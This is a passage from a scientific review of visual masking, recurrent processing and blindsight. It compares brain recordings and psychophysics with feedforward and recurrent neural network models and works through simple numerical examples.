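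Rajaei and colleagues trained a classifier for each millisecond, a program that learns to distinguish the objects using the sensor readings. Without a mask, the classifiers could distinguish uncovered objects starting at 79 ms and did best at 139 ms. With 60% of the object covered, these times rose to 123 ms and 199 ms. With 80% covered, the classifiers never succeeded reliably. People could still name these objects at better than chance, so the recordings evidently missed some of the information in their brains.

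A weak signal can look like a late one because it takes longer to rise above the noise. To check for this, Rajaei and colleagues trained the classifier on uncovered objects and tested it on covered ones, then did the reverse. If covering an object only weakened the signal, training on uncovered objects, which give the stronger signal, should have worked better. But the classifier did about equally well both ways, and the matching activity came later for covered objects, which points to a real delay.

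With the mask, the classifier could no longer reliably distinguish the covered objects at any time. The drop in its performance was significant from 185 to 237 ms, around the time performance peaked without the mask. For uncovered objects, the mask made no significant difference. A separate group of 16 people who named the objects showed the same pattern in their accuracy.

Masks can also affect the processing of plainly visible objects. Xie and colleagues used photographs of whole objects and found that an early mask reduced decoding from 110 ms onwards. They tested about twice as many people, showed the mask sooner (an SOA of 34 ms) and used objects on natural backgrounds. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement.

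A similar delay appears in recordings from inside the cortex. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019, *Nature Neuroscience*) tested people, two monkeys and AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network, on 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. They selected 266 "challenge" images, on which the primates' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's, and 149 "control" images, on which the two scores differed by no more than 0.4.

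The researchers recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT). For each image, they calculated when the object could first be identified from these signals as accurately as the monkeys identified it. The median time was 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images. IT began to respond equally early to both, so slower input cannot explain the difference. The delay also appeared when the monkeys viewed the images without a task, which suggests that the extra processing starts automatically.

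Kar and colleagues tested the effect of masks on behaviour but did not record from IT under masking. When images lasted 34 to 167 ms, a mask shown immediately afterwards impaired recognition of challenge images more than recognition of control images. With 267 ms images, the two kinds no longer differed. Together, the two studies are good evidence that hard images need extra processing time. Since the visual cortex has a limited number of stages, much of that time is probably spent on recurrent processing.

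### Which networks resemble the late activity

Rajaei and colleagues compared the MEG signals with AlexNet and with a network they call a hierarchical recurrent ResNet. Both networks recognised uncovered objects as well as people did and resembled the MEG signals for those objects. When circles covered 60% of the object, AlexNet fell well below human accuracy, and its resemblance to the signals was no longer significant at any time. The recurrent network matched human accuracy, and its resemblance to the signals was significant from 138 ms and peaked at 182 ms.

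The networks differed only in how well they fitted late activity. When Rajaei and colleagues averaged the signals for these covered objects from 80 to 150 ms, the two networks fitted them about equally well. From 151 to 300 ms, the recurrent network fitted the signals better and explained part of them that AlexNet did not.

That seems to be what recurrent processing would predict, but the recurrent network is a 152-layer residual network drawn differently. Rajaei and colleagues grouped its blocks into five layers and treated the repeated corrections within each group as passes through a loop. In a true loop every pass uses the same weights, whereas each block of the 152-layer network has its own. They cite evidence that sharing weights reduces such networks' accuracy only slightly. They also acknowledge that their model is functionally equivalent to a very deep feedforward network, and that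 performance depends on the number of nonlinear operations. They prefer to describe it as recurrent because a brain has room for only a few stages.

The comparison is therefore between networks with eight and 152 layers, which also differ in their filters and in how they rescale activity between layers. It shows that late brain activity resembles the output of many processing steps. The deep network also needed more steps for harder images. To match human accuracy, it needed 13 steps when 60% of the object was covered and 43 when 80% was covered.

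Kar and colleagues found much the same in monkeys with a different method, predicting the response at each IT site from a weighted sum of a network's features. AlexNet accounted for 44% of the explainable variation between 90 and 110 ms, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 ms. Part of this drop may come from the choice of images, because the calculation at each moment included only images whose solution emerged in IT at that moment or later. The late figures therefore reflect harder images as well as later activity.

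Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better than eight-layer ones did, by about 6 percentage points. So did a recurrent version of the four-stage CORnet. Within this one network, the first passes predicted early IT responses better than the later passes did, while the later passes were better for late responses. This is good evidence that the late activity depends on further processing of the early activity, but Kar and colleagues conclude that extra layers and recurrence are functionally equivalent here.

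### Five depths of network, with and without a mask

The network comparisons so far are based on how hard or how late an image is. Loke and colleagues compared networks directly with masked and unmasked recordings. They used EEG from Seijdel's experiment with cluttered backgrounds, and could analyse data from 59 of its 62 participants. The networks were residual networks of five depths, from 4 to 34 layers, whose accuracy they had compared with people's. In this study, depth stands in for recurrence, and each extra layer represents another step round a loop.

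Loke and colleagues averaged the trials within each of the five categories on each of the four backgrounds. This gave 20 conditions, and so 190 pairs of conditions to compare at each moment of the EEG. They looked for the weighted combination of a network's layers that best predicted the EEG differences between these pairs. To guard against fitting noise, they chose the weights using 44 people and half of the objects, and tested the prediction on the other 15 people and the other half of the objects. They repeated this 50 times with random splits.

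Loke and colleagues expected networks of all five depths to do equally well on masked trials, where only the feedforward sweep should remain, and deeper networks to do better on unmasked trials. In the published version of the paper (*Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, December 2022), they report that the networks' fits to masked and unmasked signals began to diverge at about 98 ms. After that, deeper networks explained more of the variation in the signals, with a peak at about 200 ms, but only on unmasked trials.

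Loke and colleagues accept that the detailed results in their preprint met their expectations only in part. On unmasked trials, the networks with 10, 18 and 34 layers fit the recordings better than the two shallowest networks did from 90 to 250 ms. On masked trials, they fit better only from about 90 to 122 ms and from about 174 to 237 ms. All five depths fit equally well, as predicted, only between those two periods.

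Every network explained less of the masked signals than of the unmasked ones, and the drop was larger for deeper networks. Even the four-layer network showed a drop, although it has too few layers to stand in for much recurrent processing. Some of the loss may therefore reflect noisier recordings, because the mask adds activity that no model of the target could predict.

Loke and colleagues interpret the 98 ms before the divergence as a period of purely feedforward activity. However, the divergence may reflect the arrival of signals from the mask as much as the absence of recurrence. The mask started 34 ms after the picture, and Xie and colleagues could decode images from EEG about 70 ms after they appeared. By that measure, the mask's first signals would appear about 104 ms after the picture.

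Another result counts against treating depth as recurrence. When Loke and colleagues added a network's layers to the prediction one at a time, the fit stopped improving well before the last layer. The 34-layer network reached its best fit at layer 9, and the 18-layer network at layer 7. Layers 3 to 5 accounted for at least half of the fit in all the deeper networks. If later layers corresponded to later rounds of recurrence, they should have helped explain later brain activity, but they added nothing. Deeper networks seem to fit better because of what their early layers learn.

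The 34-layer network was far more accurate at recognition than the 10-layer one but did not match the brain much better. On unmasked trials, it explained significantly more of the EEG only at about 102–126 ms and 184 ms. All the networks were far below the noise ceiling. Loke and colleagues suggest that residual networks capture only one form of recurrence, in which each step adds to the last. They suggest that models also need forms in which later activity suppresses or multiplies earlier activity.

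### How a mask changes the features in visual cortex

Xie and colleagues used a network to describe the brain's activity under two masking conditions, without proposing it as a model of either. Each photograph appeared for 17 ms, and the mask began either 17 ms or 600 ms after it disappeared. The late mask left about the first 600 ms of processing undisturbed while keeping the overall sequence of images the same. They recorded EEG from 31 people and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) from 27, including four who took part in both. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, so it locates activity precisely but blurs its timing over several seconds.

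The amount of information about the objects was fairly similar under the two masks. To find out whether the information took the same form, Xie and colleagues used cross-decoding: they trained a classifier on signals from one masking condition and tested it on the other. If uninterrupted processing merely strengthened the patterns already present, the classifier should have transferred well. It transferred well up to the first peak, at about 110 ms. From 120 ms onwards it performed clearly worse across conditions than within them, with the largest gap at 200 ms.

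Noise alone is an unlikely explanation, because classifiers trained and tested under the early mask still worked well. The patterns were apparently different, not just fainter. Uninterrupted processing also made the patterns last longer. When the mask came late, a classifier trained at one moment worked at a wider range of other moments.

The fMRI results were more extreme. In early visual cortex (V1, V2 and V3), classifiers transferred between the conditions no better than chance. In the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), which responds more strongly to objects than to scrambled versions of them, they transferred poorly but reliably. If the early mask leaves the feedforward sweep intact, V1 should carry the sweep's pattern under both conditions, so some transfer might be expected there. Transfer may have failed because late activity swamps that pattern in the slow fMRI signal, or because the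 mask changes more than recurrence.

To describe the difference in form, Xie and colleagues compared each brain area with the eight layers of AlexNet. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and late layers respond to complex features that help to separate categories. The layer that best matches an area therefore indicates how complex that area's features are. They call the network a reference model and say it is not meant to capture recurrence. They use it to measure feature complexity, which a feedforward network can do even if the brain works quite differently.

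Layer 2 matched early visual cortex best under both masks. In LOC, the best match was layer 4 when the mask came early and layer 8, the last layer, when it came late. Uninterrupted processing thus seems to shift LOC from mid-level towards high-level features. In the EEG data, resemblance to the middle and late layers differed between the masks mainly from 300 to 500 ms. A second network, ResNet-50, gave the same overall pattern.

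The statistical evidence for the shift in LOC is modest (p = 0.039), and under the early mask the 95% confidence interval for the best layer ran from 4 to 8. Xie and colleagues also cannot tell whether recurrence adds high-level features that the feedforward sweep lacks or amplifies existing ones, for example through attention.

The early mask made recognition harder but did not abolish it. In the EEG sessions, people still did well above chance under the early mask. In the scanner, where they had to notice when an object appeared twice in a row, their d′ was 2.0 with the early mask and 4.5 with the late one. These tasks also did not test whether people could recognise objects that they reported not seeing, so the mid-level features cannot be taken as the content of unseen vision.

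### The network's place in the comparison

As in the behavioural comparisons, the network has no masked state. In the example of the dog, the cat and the bus, a mask would change the brain's column of numbers but not the network's. The comparison can still show when and where a network's features resemble brain activity with late processing intact, and how that resemblance changes when a mask interrupts that processing.

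The closest approximation to two states is to read one network at different steps, as Kar and colleagues did with CORnet. Rajaei and colleagues also read their deep network before any of its repeated steps, when it matched neither human accuracy nor the MEG signals for covered objects. Reading a network early shows how much its first steps achieve alone, but it doesn't disturb those steps. By contrast, a brain shown a mask keeps processing while signals from the mask arrive on top of those from the first image.

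## Showing the mask to the model itself

To mask a network, an experimenter has to show it two images in succession, and the network has to retain some trace of the first when the second arrives. An ordinary feedforward network turns each image into a set of scores and retains nothing of it, so showing a mask after a picture of a dog doesn't change the dog's scores.

By the late 1960s, psychologists were building models that retain a trace of the last image to explain how masks make a target harder to see. They later disagreed about whether the explanation requires feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones. Both sides successfully simulated the same experiments, so a drop in a modern network's accuracy under masking may not show whether human masking depends on feedback.

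### What a mask might do

Two older explanations of masking are integration and interruption. In integration, the visual system merges images that arrive close together in time, and the mask's contours hide the target's. In interruption, the target arrives intact, but the mask takes over processing before the visual system has finished with the target. In *Competition for Consciousness Among Visual Events*, Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink (2000) compare this to a shop clerk who cuts short one customer when another walks in, an analogy they take from the psychologist Paul Kolers.

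Integration should be strongest when target and mask appear together. Metacontrast is absent when they appear and vanish together and strongest when the mask starts somewhat later. If the mask starts much later, people identify the target well again, so a graph of accuracy against SOA is U-shaped. Di Lollo and colleagues put the bottom of the U at 50 to 150 ms in most experiments, but its position depends on the task. In a study that Breitmeyer reviews, masking was strongest at an SOA of 10 ms when people judged the target's outline and at 40 ms when they judged its brightness.

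For many years the usual explanation of the U was inhibition between a fast channel and a slow one, which requires no feedback from later areas. A stimulus sets off a brief, fast signal and a slower, longer-lasting one that carries the detail. The mask's fast signal inhibits the target's slow signal if the two coincide. Suppose the slow signal takes 60 ms longer to arrive. If the mask starts with the target, its fast signal arrives too early to have much effect. If it starts 60 ms later, the two signals coincide. If it starts 200 ms later, the target's slow signal has already got through.

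### The argument for feedback

Di Lollo and colleagues challenged this account with a display in which the mask has no separate onset. Up to 16 small rings appeared for 10 ms, each with a gap at the top, bottom, left or right. A larger ring around one of them marked it as the target and acted as the mask. Then everything vanished except the larger ring, which stayed on for up to 320 ms. Two practised observers, who completed 8,000 trials each, pressed a button to show where the target's gap had been.

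When the mask vanished with the target, observers usually answered correctly. When the mask stayed on after the target vanished, accuracy fell, and much further if the screen contained many rings. In later experiments, four dots around the target had the same effect, as long as the display contained other rings. When the dots stayed on for a long time, observers saw nothing between them.

The SOA in these displays is zero, so a fast signal from the mask cannot catch up with an earlier, slower one from the target. The mask's disappearance does not explain the masking either, because masking was just as strong in an earlier experiment where the mask stayed on until the observer answered. Nor does a long mask simply overwhelm a short target, because people see the target well if the mask comes on first and the two then vanish together.

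Di Lollo and colleagues proposed that the visual system checks its first guess against what is still on the screen:

1. The feedforward sweep carries the image from a lower level, which holds fine spatial detail, to a higher level, which forms a hypothesis, such as "a small ring with a gap on the left, inside a larger ring".
2. The higher level sends the hypothesis back to the lower level, where the visual system compares it with the activity there at that moment.
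3. If the screen is unchanged, or has gone blank and left a fading trace, the two match. After enough rounds of this, the observer sees the target.
4. If only the mask is left, the two do not match. A new hypothesis, "a larger ring with nothing in it", replaces the first, and the observer sees that instead.

They called this object substitution. It explains why the number of rings should matter. Attention takes longer to find the target among many rings, so more of the rounds happen when only the mask is left. Masking should then be weaker if the target stands out or a cue marks its position in advance, and further experiments found both effects.

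The same process produces the U-shaped curve of target visibility against SOA in ordinary metacontrast. If target and mask vanish together, their traces fade together and still match the hypothesis, so the target is visible. At a longer SOA, only the mask remains when the hypothesis returns, and the target is harder to see. At even longer SOAs, the target has gone through enough rounds of processing to be seen before the mask appears. Di Lollo and colleagues built a computer model of this process, with a loop between V1 and a later area for each location in the visual field, and it fitted their data closely.

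### The same results without it

Francis and Hermens (2002), in *Comment on "Competition for Consciousness Among Visual Events"*, replied with simulations in which existing models of masking by Weisstein (1968), Bridgeman (1978) and Francis (2000) reproduced the data. They concluded that feedback of this kind was unnecessary. None of the models had been designed to deal with attention, so Francis and Hermens assumed that the mask's signal grows stronger when there are more items on the screen, while the target's stays the same.

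None of these models tests a hypothesis against the input, but some contain loops. Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink (2002), in *Object Substitution Without Reentry?*, point out that only Weisstein's is strictly feedforward. Bridgeman's, for example, relies on lateral inhibition.

Their main complaint was about attention. Every existing model produces more masking when the mask is stronger, so letting the number of items strengthen the mask was bound to give the right result. The assumption also fits poorly with what psychologists know about attention, which works on a scale of whole degrees. The dots were only a sixth of a degree from the target, so attention could hardly strengthen them without strengthening the target too.

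They had a better objection, based on data. Ordinary metacontrast shrinks or disappears when people's eyes have adapted to the dark. Weisstein's model can explain this because it relies on inhibition between contours, which is weak or absent in the dark. But masking by a lingering mask is as strong in the dark as in the light, and the model cannot explain both findings. This counts heavily against Weisstein's model but does not rule out other kinds of feedforward model.

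*Reentrant processing mediates object substitution masking* (Di Lollo, 2014) describes a feedforward model that Põder proposed in 2013. In this model, a lingering mask adds noise to the target's internal trace. The noise builds up for as long as the mask stays on, so the trace is badly degraded if attention arrives late. The model fitted the data from 2000 even better than the feedback model had.

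By then, Argyropoulos, Gellatly and colleagues had made the task harder and found that the number of items no longer changed the strength of masking (*Set size and mask duration do not interact in object substitution masking*, 2013). In the easier task, people shown a single item had scored so close to 100% that the mask's effect could not show. Di Lollo and colleagues had considered this possibility in 2000 and rejected it, but in 2014 Di Lollo accepted it and called both models "misguided". The models had opposite mechanisms, yet both had closely fitted a pattern that came largely from the limits of the accuracy scale.

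Di Lollo still defends feedback, on other evidence. He describes two EEG experiments that measured a signal indicating that the viewer's brain has located the target. When four dots lingered around the target, people identified it less well, but the signal was unaffected. When 23 dots scattered over the target made it equally hard to identify, the signal vanished. The lingering dots therefore do something other than add noise, and they do it after the brain has located the target. This is a serious problem for Põder's account, but it does not prove that the dots disrupt feedback, since they could instead disrupt a late feedforward stage.

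Breitmeyer, who helped develop the account based on fast and slow channels, came to hold a position between the two camps. He still believes that the mask's fast channel inhibits the target's slow one, but now thinks it does so by suppressing feedback. In recordings from monkey V1, a metacontrast mask barely changed the first burst of activity but weakened a later one. Breitmeyer attributes the later burst to feedback, while the experimenters linked it to the target's disappearance.

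Breitmeyer also reports that a mask can still hide a target even when a second mask makes the first one hard to see. This is hard to reconcile with object substitution as a general account of masking, because that account seems to require that people see the mask in place of the target.

### One unit with a memory

A single unit is enough to show how little a system needs in order to be masked. Let its activity follow the rule

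h(t) = 0.8·h(t−1) + x(t),

where x(t) is the input at step t. The unit keeps 80% of its previous activity at each step and loses the rest. If a target supplies an input of 1 for two steps and the screen then goes blank, the activity is 1, then 1.8, 1.44 and 1.152.

If a mask supplies −1 at steps 3 and 4, the third value becomes 0.8 × 1.8 − 1 = 0.44, and the fourth becomes 0.8 × 0.44 − 1 = −0.648. A later stage that reads the unit at step 4 and treats a positive value as "target present" then misses the target, which it would have detected without the mask.

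This model has no second area to provide feedback. The 0.8 is a recurrent weight in the terms used earlier, but it could equally stand for the electrical charge that leaks slowly out of a single nerve cell. Masking therefore needs memory over time but not feedback between areas.

The unit can also produce the U-shaped curve. Suppose the target and mask each last two steps, and the later stage uses the highest value the unit reaches. The table gives this value when both signals travel at the same speed and when the target's signal arrives two steps late, as it would in a slow channel.

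| SOA (steps) | Highest value, equal speeds | Highest value, slow target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.648 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

When the target and mask have equal speeds, masking is strongest when they start together, as in integration. When the target is slow, the value first falls and then rises as the SOA increases, and masking is strongest at an SOA of two steps.

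A mask that starts with the target and stays on after it also works on this unit. Suppose the target supplies 2 for one step and the mask supplies −1, so that the activity is 1. If both then vanish, the next values are 0.8 and 0.64. If the mask stays on, they are −0.2 and −1.16. The longer the later stage takes to reach the unit, the less of the target's signal remains. This is roughly Põder's explanation, with a steady inhibitory input in place of noise.

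The unit shows that neither a drop in accuracy nor a U-shaped curve is evidence of feedback in a model, but it doesn't show which mechanism brains use. Observations such as the EEG signal and the masking in the dark are more helpful, because they test the processing that precedes the answer, or conditions under which one mechanism should fail.

### Masking a network that completes pictures

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) showed a mask to an object-recognition network. They first tested 21 people on pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruit and vehicles, many of them visible only through a few small openings. Without a mask, people chose the right category on 80% of trials when about 35% of the object was visible, and on 59% when about 10% was visible (chance was 20%). A noise mask lowered accuracy for these partial objects at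 SOAs up to 100 ms, but for whole objects only at the shortest SOAs.

Tang and colleagues also had recordings from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients who had seen such pictures without a mask. In a separate group of 33 people, masking tended to impair recognition more for the pictures that had produced later responses in the patients' visual cortex. The correlation was weak (r = 0.37) and came from only two electrodes, but it remained after they allowed for how hard each picture was, so general difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

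The first version of the model was AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network, with a classifier trained only on whole objects to read out its answers. It did well above chance on partial objects but clearly worse than people when less than 40% of the object was visible. The next version added recurrent connections among the 4,096 units of the last layer before the output. These connections formed a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and pulls its activity towards the nearest stored pattern.

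For example, a network of four units can store the pattern +1, +1, −1, −1. The weight between two units is +1 if the pattern gives them the same sign and −1 if it gives them opposite signs. Suppose the network starts from a damaged copy, +1, +1, −1, +1, in which the last unit is wrong. Each of the other three units contributes −1 to the last unit's input, for a total of −3, so it switches to −1. The inputs to the other three match their current signs, so they don't change, and the network has repaired the pattern in one step.

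Tang and colleagues stored one pattern in the network for each whole object. When the network is shown a partial picture, its activity starts away from these patterns and moves towards one of them over many steps. This raised accuracy on partial objects to 57%, significantly higher than the same layer achieved without the loop. Over time, the objects that were hard for the network also became more similar to those that were hard for people.

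Tang and colleagues masked the network by passing the mask through AlexNet's earlier layers and feeding the resulting features into the loop after a set number of steps. Accuracy was 58% when the mask arrived at step 256 and 37% when it arrived at step 2. They acknowledge that they cannot convert steps into milliseconds, so the result agrees with the human data only in that earlier masks do more harm.

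It is also unclear what the mask did. The network improves as it runs, so cutting it short would lower its score even if the mask had no other effect. A score of 37% might mean that the mask pushed the activity away from the right pattern, or only that the activity had not yet come close to that pattern by step 2. Reading the same network at step 2 without a mask would distinguish the two. If the scores were equal, the mask would only be cutting processing short, like the second customer in Kolers's analogy.

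The network also had an advantage over the volunteers because it had stored the whole version of every object, while they had not seen these particular objects before the experiment. The volunteers could also complete partial views of entirely unfamiliar shapes. The loop helped the network with unfamiliar shapes too, but again the network had already stored the whole versions.

Tang and colleagues raise the problem that a recurrent network can be unrolled into a feedforward copy with one layer for each step. Adding a mask does not solve this, because the mask's features would enter the copy at a later layer and the scores would be the same. They point out that a loop can run for as many steps as a picture requires, while the copy has a fixed number of layers.

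### Rapid streams of pictures

When photographs follow each other quickly, each one masks the one before. Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues, in *Lateral recurrence supports dynamic object recognition*, used such streams to compare people with networks whose only recurrent connections are lateral. Thirty-six people watched for a category that changed on every trial, such as flowers, in streams that showed each picture for 13, 40, 80 or 160 ms. They did better than chance even at 13 ms, and improved when each picture was shown for longer. The networks received the same streams, but each picture lasted a varying number of network steps instead of milliseconds.

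An experimenter can tell a person to look for flowers, but these networks output only the categories they were trained on. Sörensen and colleagues therefore averaged the network's outputs for ten other pictures of flowers to get a prototype. They correlated the network's output at every step of a stream with this prototype and kept the highest correlation. If these peaks are usually higher for streams with flowers than for streams without them, the network can detect the target, and the size of the difference gives a d′ that can be compared with the human one.

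In an earlier study from 2023, their network BLnext matched people's d′ for pictures shown for 13 to 80 ms but never reached the human level at 160 ms. They suspected either a technical fault or a lack of top-down recurrence. To find out which, they built a better network, BLresnet, without adding any top-down connections.

BLresnet is a residual network in which half of the computation in each block sits inside a loop. At the first step, activity passes only through the feedforward half. At later steps, the loop feeds each block's earlier result back into it. Earlier networks of this kind learned separate settings for rescaling activity at each step and could not properly run for more steps than they were trained on. Sörensen and colleagues used the same settings at every step. They trained BLresnet for eight steps, and it remained fairly stable well beyond that.

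The larger version, BLresnet34, reached human performance at 160 ms, so the earlier failure was not due to a limit of lateral recurrence. But it outperformed people on the fastest streams. The smaller BLresnet18 matched human performance from 13 to 80 ms but fell just short at 160 ms, so neither version matched people across the whole range.

Even the matches meet a fairly lenient standard. The duration of a step isn't fixed, so a match means that some number of steps per picture produces the human score. A harder test would use one step duration for all the streams. If two steps stand for 40 ms, eight should stand for 160 ms, and the same network should match people at both durations.

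### Masking and cluttered backgrounds

Sörensen and colleagues next turned to the experiment by Seijdel and colleagues in which masking impaired people's performance more when objects had complex backgrounds. They wanted to find the effect within a single recurrent network rather than by comparing shallow networks with deep ones.

The researchers first looked for the effect without using a mask. They gave each network a still picture and recorded its answer after every step, treating early answers as masked viewing and late answers as unmasked viewing. All four networks improved from step to step. Only BLresnet34 improved clearly more for objects on complex backgrounds, and only it ended up equally accurate on all backgrounds, as people do without a mask.

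The table shows the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. BLnet is the older design that BLnext is based on, and BLnet_v2 is the same design after Sörensen and colleagues retrained it with their own method.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Correct at step 1 | Correct at step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLnet | 28.9 | 57.0% | 62.6% |
| BLnet_v2 | 28.9 | 59.9% | 69.7% |
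| BLresnet18 | 11.7 | 2.9% | 68.2% |
| BLresnet34 | 21.8 | 38.2% | 71.7% |

Sörensen and colleagues suggest that the other networks' first steps were too weak to handle even simple scenes, which left no room for a selective benefit from later steps. That fits BLresnet18, which hardly works at step 1, but not the two BLnets, which were more accurate than BLresnet34 at that step, at least on ImageNet. Their problem seems to be at the last step, where the background still affected their accuracy. Lateral recurrence is evidently not enough to produce the human pattern, and with only one of the four networks succeeding, it is hard to say what else a network needs.

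They then showed an actual mask, but only to BLresnet34. Each picture stayed on for two or eight steps, and then either a mask or a blank followed. When a blank followed a two-step picture, the network's score for the correct category rose for one more step and then decayed. When a mask followed, the score fell without rising first. After an eight-step picture, the score fell as soon as the picture disappeared, and fell faster with the mask. As in people, the mask did more harm after a brief picture than after a long one.

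This network has no top-down connections, so a mask can disrupt lateral recurrence on its own. The network of Wyatte and colleagues, described earlier, did have feedback between stages, and a mask impaired that one too. Susceptibility to masking therefore cannot reveal which kind of recurrence a system has. (Whether lateral recurrence would satisfy recurrent processing theory is a separate matter.)

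### Brief pictures without a mask

BLresnet34 fails to match people in the condition that seems easiest, when a blank screen follows a brief picture. The network improves for only one more step after the picture disappears. People who see a picture for 34 ms and then a blank perform about as well as a network that receives the picture for more than five steps. The human visual system keeps processing the picture after it has gone, whereas the network does so very little.

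This also weakens the masking result, because a masking effect is the difference between masked and unmasked viewing, and the network's unmasked condition is wrong for brief pictures. The mask could remove only one step of further processing from the network, compared with several steps' worth in people.

Sörensen and colleagues think the network may need top-down recurrence, which could strengthen and stabilise the first response much as attention does. That is possible, but the network's training is a simpler explanation. Every training picture stayed on for all eight steps, so training never required the network to retain a picture after it vanished. Sörensen and colleagues recommend training on changing images next. If a network with the same connections were trained on brief pictures and then kept improving through the blank, that would show it doesn't need top-down recurrence.

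Tang and colleagues' network gives some reason to expect this. In the equation for its loop, the picture sets only the starting activity, and each later step depends on the activity before it. Yet the network keeps improving for many steps, using connections within a single layer. It can do this because it has stored an answer for each object in advance, which would work poorly for the variety of ordinary photographs. But it does show that lateral recurrence can continue without the picture.

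### Changing the state and keeping the picture

A mask changes the input while the network still holds activity from the target. Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, instead kept the input fixed. Their networks received still pictures of one item, a piece of clothing or a bag, covering 50% to 75% of another. A basic recurrent network had to name the upper item at the first step and the lower one at the second.

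Recurrent networks generally recognised the hidden item better if they first had to name the item on top of it. Kang and colleagues call this explaining away. Once a network has identified the top item, it can attribute the odd shape of the part still visible to that item rather than to the hidden one.

To test this, they let the network complete its first step, then replaced its internal activity with that of an identical network looking at a different picture. The second picture had the same lower item, but its upper item differed in category, angle, or both. The original picture stayed in place throughout. Accuracy for the hidden item dropped, most when they replaced activity in the lower layers. When they reversed the roles, accuracy for the upper item, which was in full view, hardly changed.

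In object substitution, a mask impairs perception by creating a mismatch between what the system has inferred and what it now receives. Kang and colleagues created the same general kind of mismatch inside the network, and identified which layers it affected and which information the network had been using. The experiments on masked networks have not revealed as much about how those networks' errors arise.

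Their other results don't show that loops are essential. A deep feedforward network did nearly as well as the best recurrent one. Feedforward networks also benefited from naming the object in front first when Kang and colleagues had them do so at an earlier layer. People showed a similar benefit in an online experiment, where 41 participants named the hidden object correctly on 76.5% of trials right after seeing the object in front of it by itself, and on 72.5% right after seeing a different object. An earlier picture can thus help people and networks recognize what is in a later one if it contains relevant information about the later picture.

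The same exchange of activity could help distinguish between the accounts of masking. An experimenter could run one copy of a network with a mask and another with a blank, then transfer a single layer's activity from the unmasked copy to the masked one while the mask is still on. If accuracy recovered only when a late layer was restored, the mask would have disrupted processing there and left the early layers' information about the target intact.

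## Simulating damage to primary visual cortex

A mask interrupts the processing of one image, whereas damage to V1 is permanent and affects every later image. To simulate this damage, researchers train a network to recognise images, weaken or remove an early stage, and test the network again without further training. The result resembles blindsight only if the network still answers well above chance and also shows some counterpart of the patient's report that they can't see the image.

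### A network that rates its own answers

Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, used low and uninformative confidence as that counterpart. For each image, their network outputs an answer and an estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

For the blindsight simulation, each network learned to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 3 and 9. An image passes through three convolutional layers and then three fully connected layers, the last of which has 100 units. One output layer turns the activity of these units into the answer, and another turns it into the confidence estimate.

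The network learned both outputs at the same time. For each training image, the target for the answer was the correct digit, and the target for confidence was 1 if the network's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A network that is right on 80% of a certain kind of image should therefore learn to give those images a confidence of about 0.8.

Webb and colleagues varied the contrast of each image from 10% to 100% and added random noise to every pixel, because clean digits would have been too easy. They trained the networks for the blindsight simulation on noisier images, with noise levels of 3 to 4 instead of the 1 to 2 used in most of the paper. At the higher levels, most pixels end up pure black or pure white.

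### The lesion

Webb and colleagues then multiplied all activity in the first layer by 0.01 and changed nothing else. The remaining 1% stands for signals that reach the rest of the visual cortex without passing through V1. They tested 100 networks, with and without this lesion, on new digits at five contrasts from 50% to 90% and a noise level of 4.

In the intact networks, meta-d′ was about equal to d′, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as d′ allowed. In the lesioned networks, d′ stayed high but meta-d′ was about zero. Confidence was much lower overall, and its distribution was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

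A general drop in confidence cannot explain the low meta-d′. Webb and colleagues set the boundaries between confidence levels separately for each condition, using the values the networks produced in it. If a lesioned network had given its right answers a confidence of 0.52 and its wrong ones 0.51, these boundaries would have captured the difference. Meta-d′ was slightly negative, which they attribute to confidence distributions that are far from the bell curves the measure assumes.

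Some data suggest that blindsight patients have a meta-d′ well below normal but above zero. Webb and colleagues report that their model can produce either this pattern or a meta-d′ of zero. This flexibility makes the human data a weaker test of the model.

### Why decisions survive and confidence does not

Webb and colleagues' analysis of intact networks (trained at the lower noise levels) suggests an explanation for the lesion's effect, though they do not trace that effect through the layers. More than 97% of the variation among the 100 units lay along two dimensions. An image's position on the first dimension predicted the network's answer almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 is perfect), and its position on the second predicted confidence (R² = 0.90). The second position was roughly the first with its sign removed (R² = 0.86), so the answer depends on whether the evidence is positive or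 negative, and confidence depends on how far it is from zero.

After the lesion, confidence is low and no longer tracks accuracy. If the lesion shrank the evidence and confidence shrank with it, that would explain only the low confidence. Dividing every confidence value by 100 leaves the values in the same order, so meta-d′ would stay the same.

The explanation is probably missing the fixed offsets that a network's units add to their input, which the lesion does not shrink. Two units are enough to show the effect. Let e be the evidence, positive for a 9 and negative for a 3. The first unit outputs e + 0.1 and the second outputs −e + 0.1, but each outputs 0 if its result would be negative. The answer depends on the first output minus the second, and confidence is their sum.

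| Evidence | Answer value, intact | Confidence, intact | Answer value, lesioned | Confidence, lesioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −1.1 | 1.1 | −0.02 | 0.2 |

In the intact version, the evidence is strong enough to switch one unit off, so the sum of the two units' outputs grows with the evidence in either direction. The lesion multiplies the evidence by 0.01, so both units stay on. The evidence then raises one output by as much as it lowers the other, so their sum is always 0.2. The difference between the outputs still has the right sign, so every answer is the same as before.

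Real networks have many more units, but the same reasoning applies. Confidence needs a V-shaped response, high for strong evidence on either side and low in the middle. Networks produce this shape with units that change their behaviour when their input crosses zero. If the input becomes so small that the offsets keep most units on the same side of zero for every image, the network's response becomes almost linear. A linear response can still separate 3s from 9s, but it can't be high at both ends and low in the middle. Recording the later layers of a lesioned network would show whether this happens.

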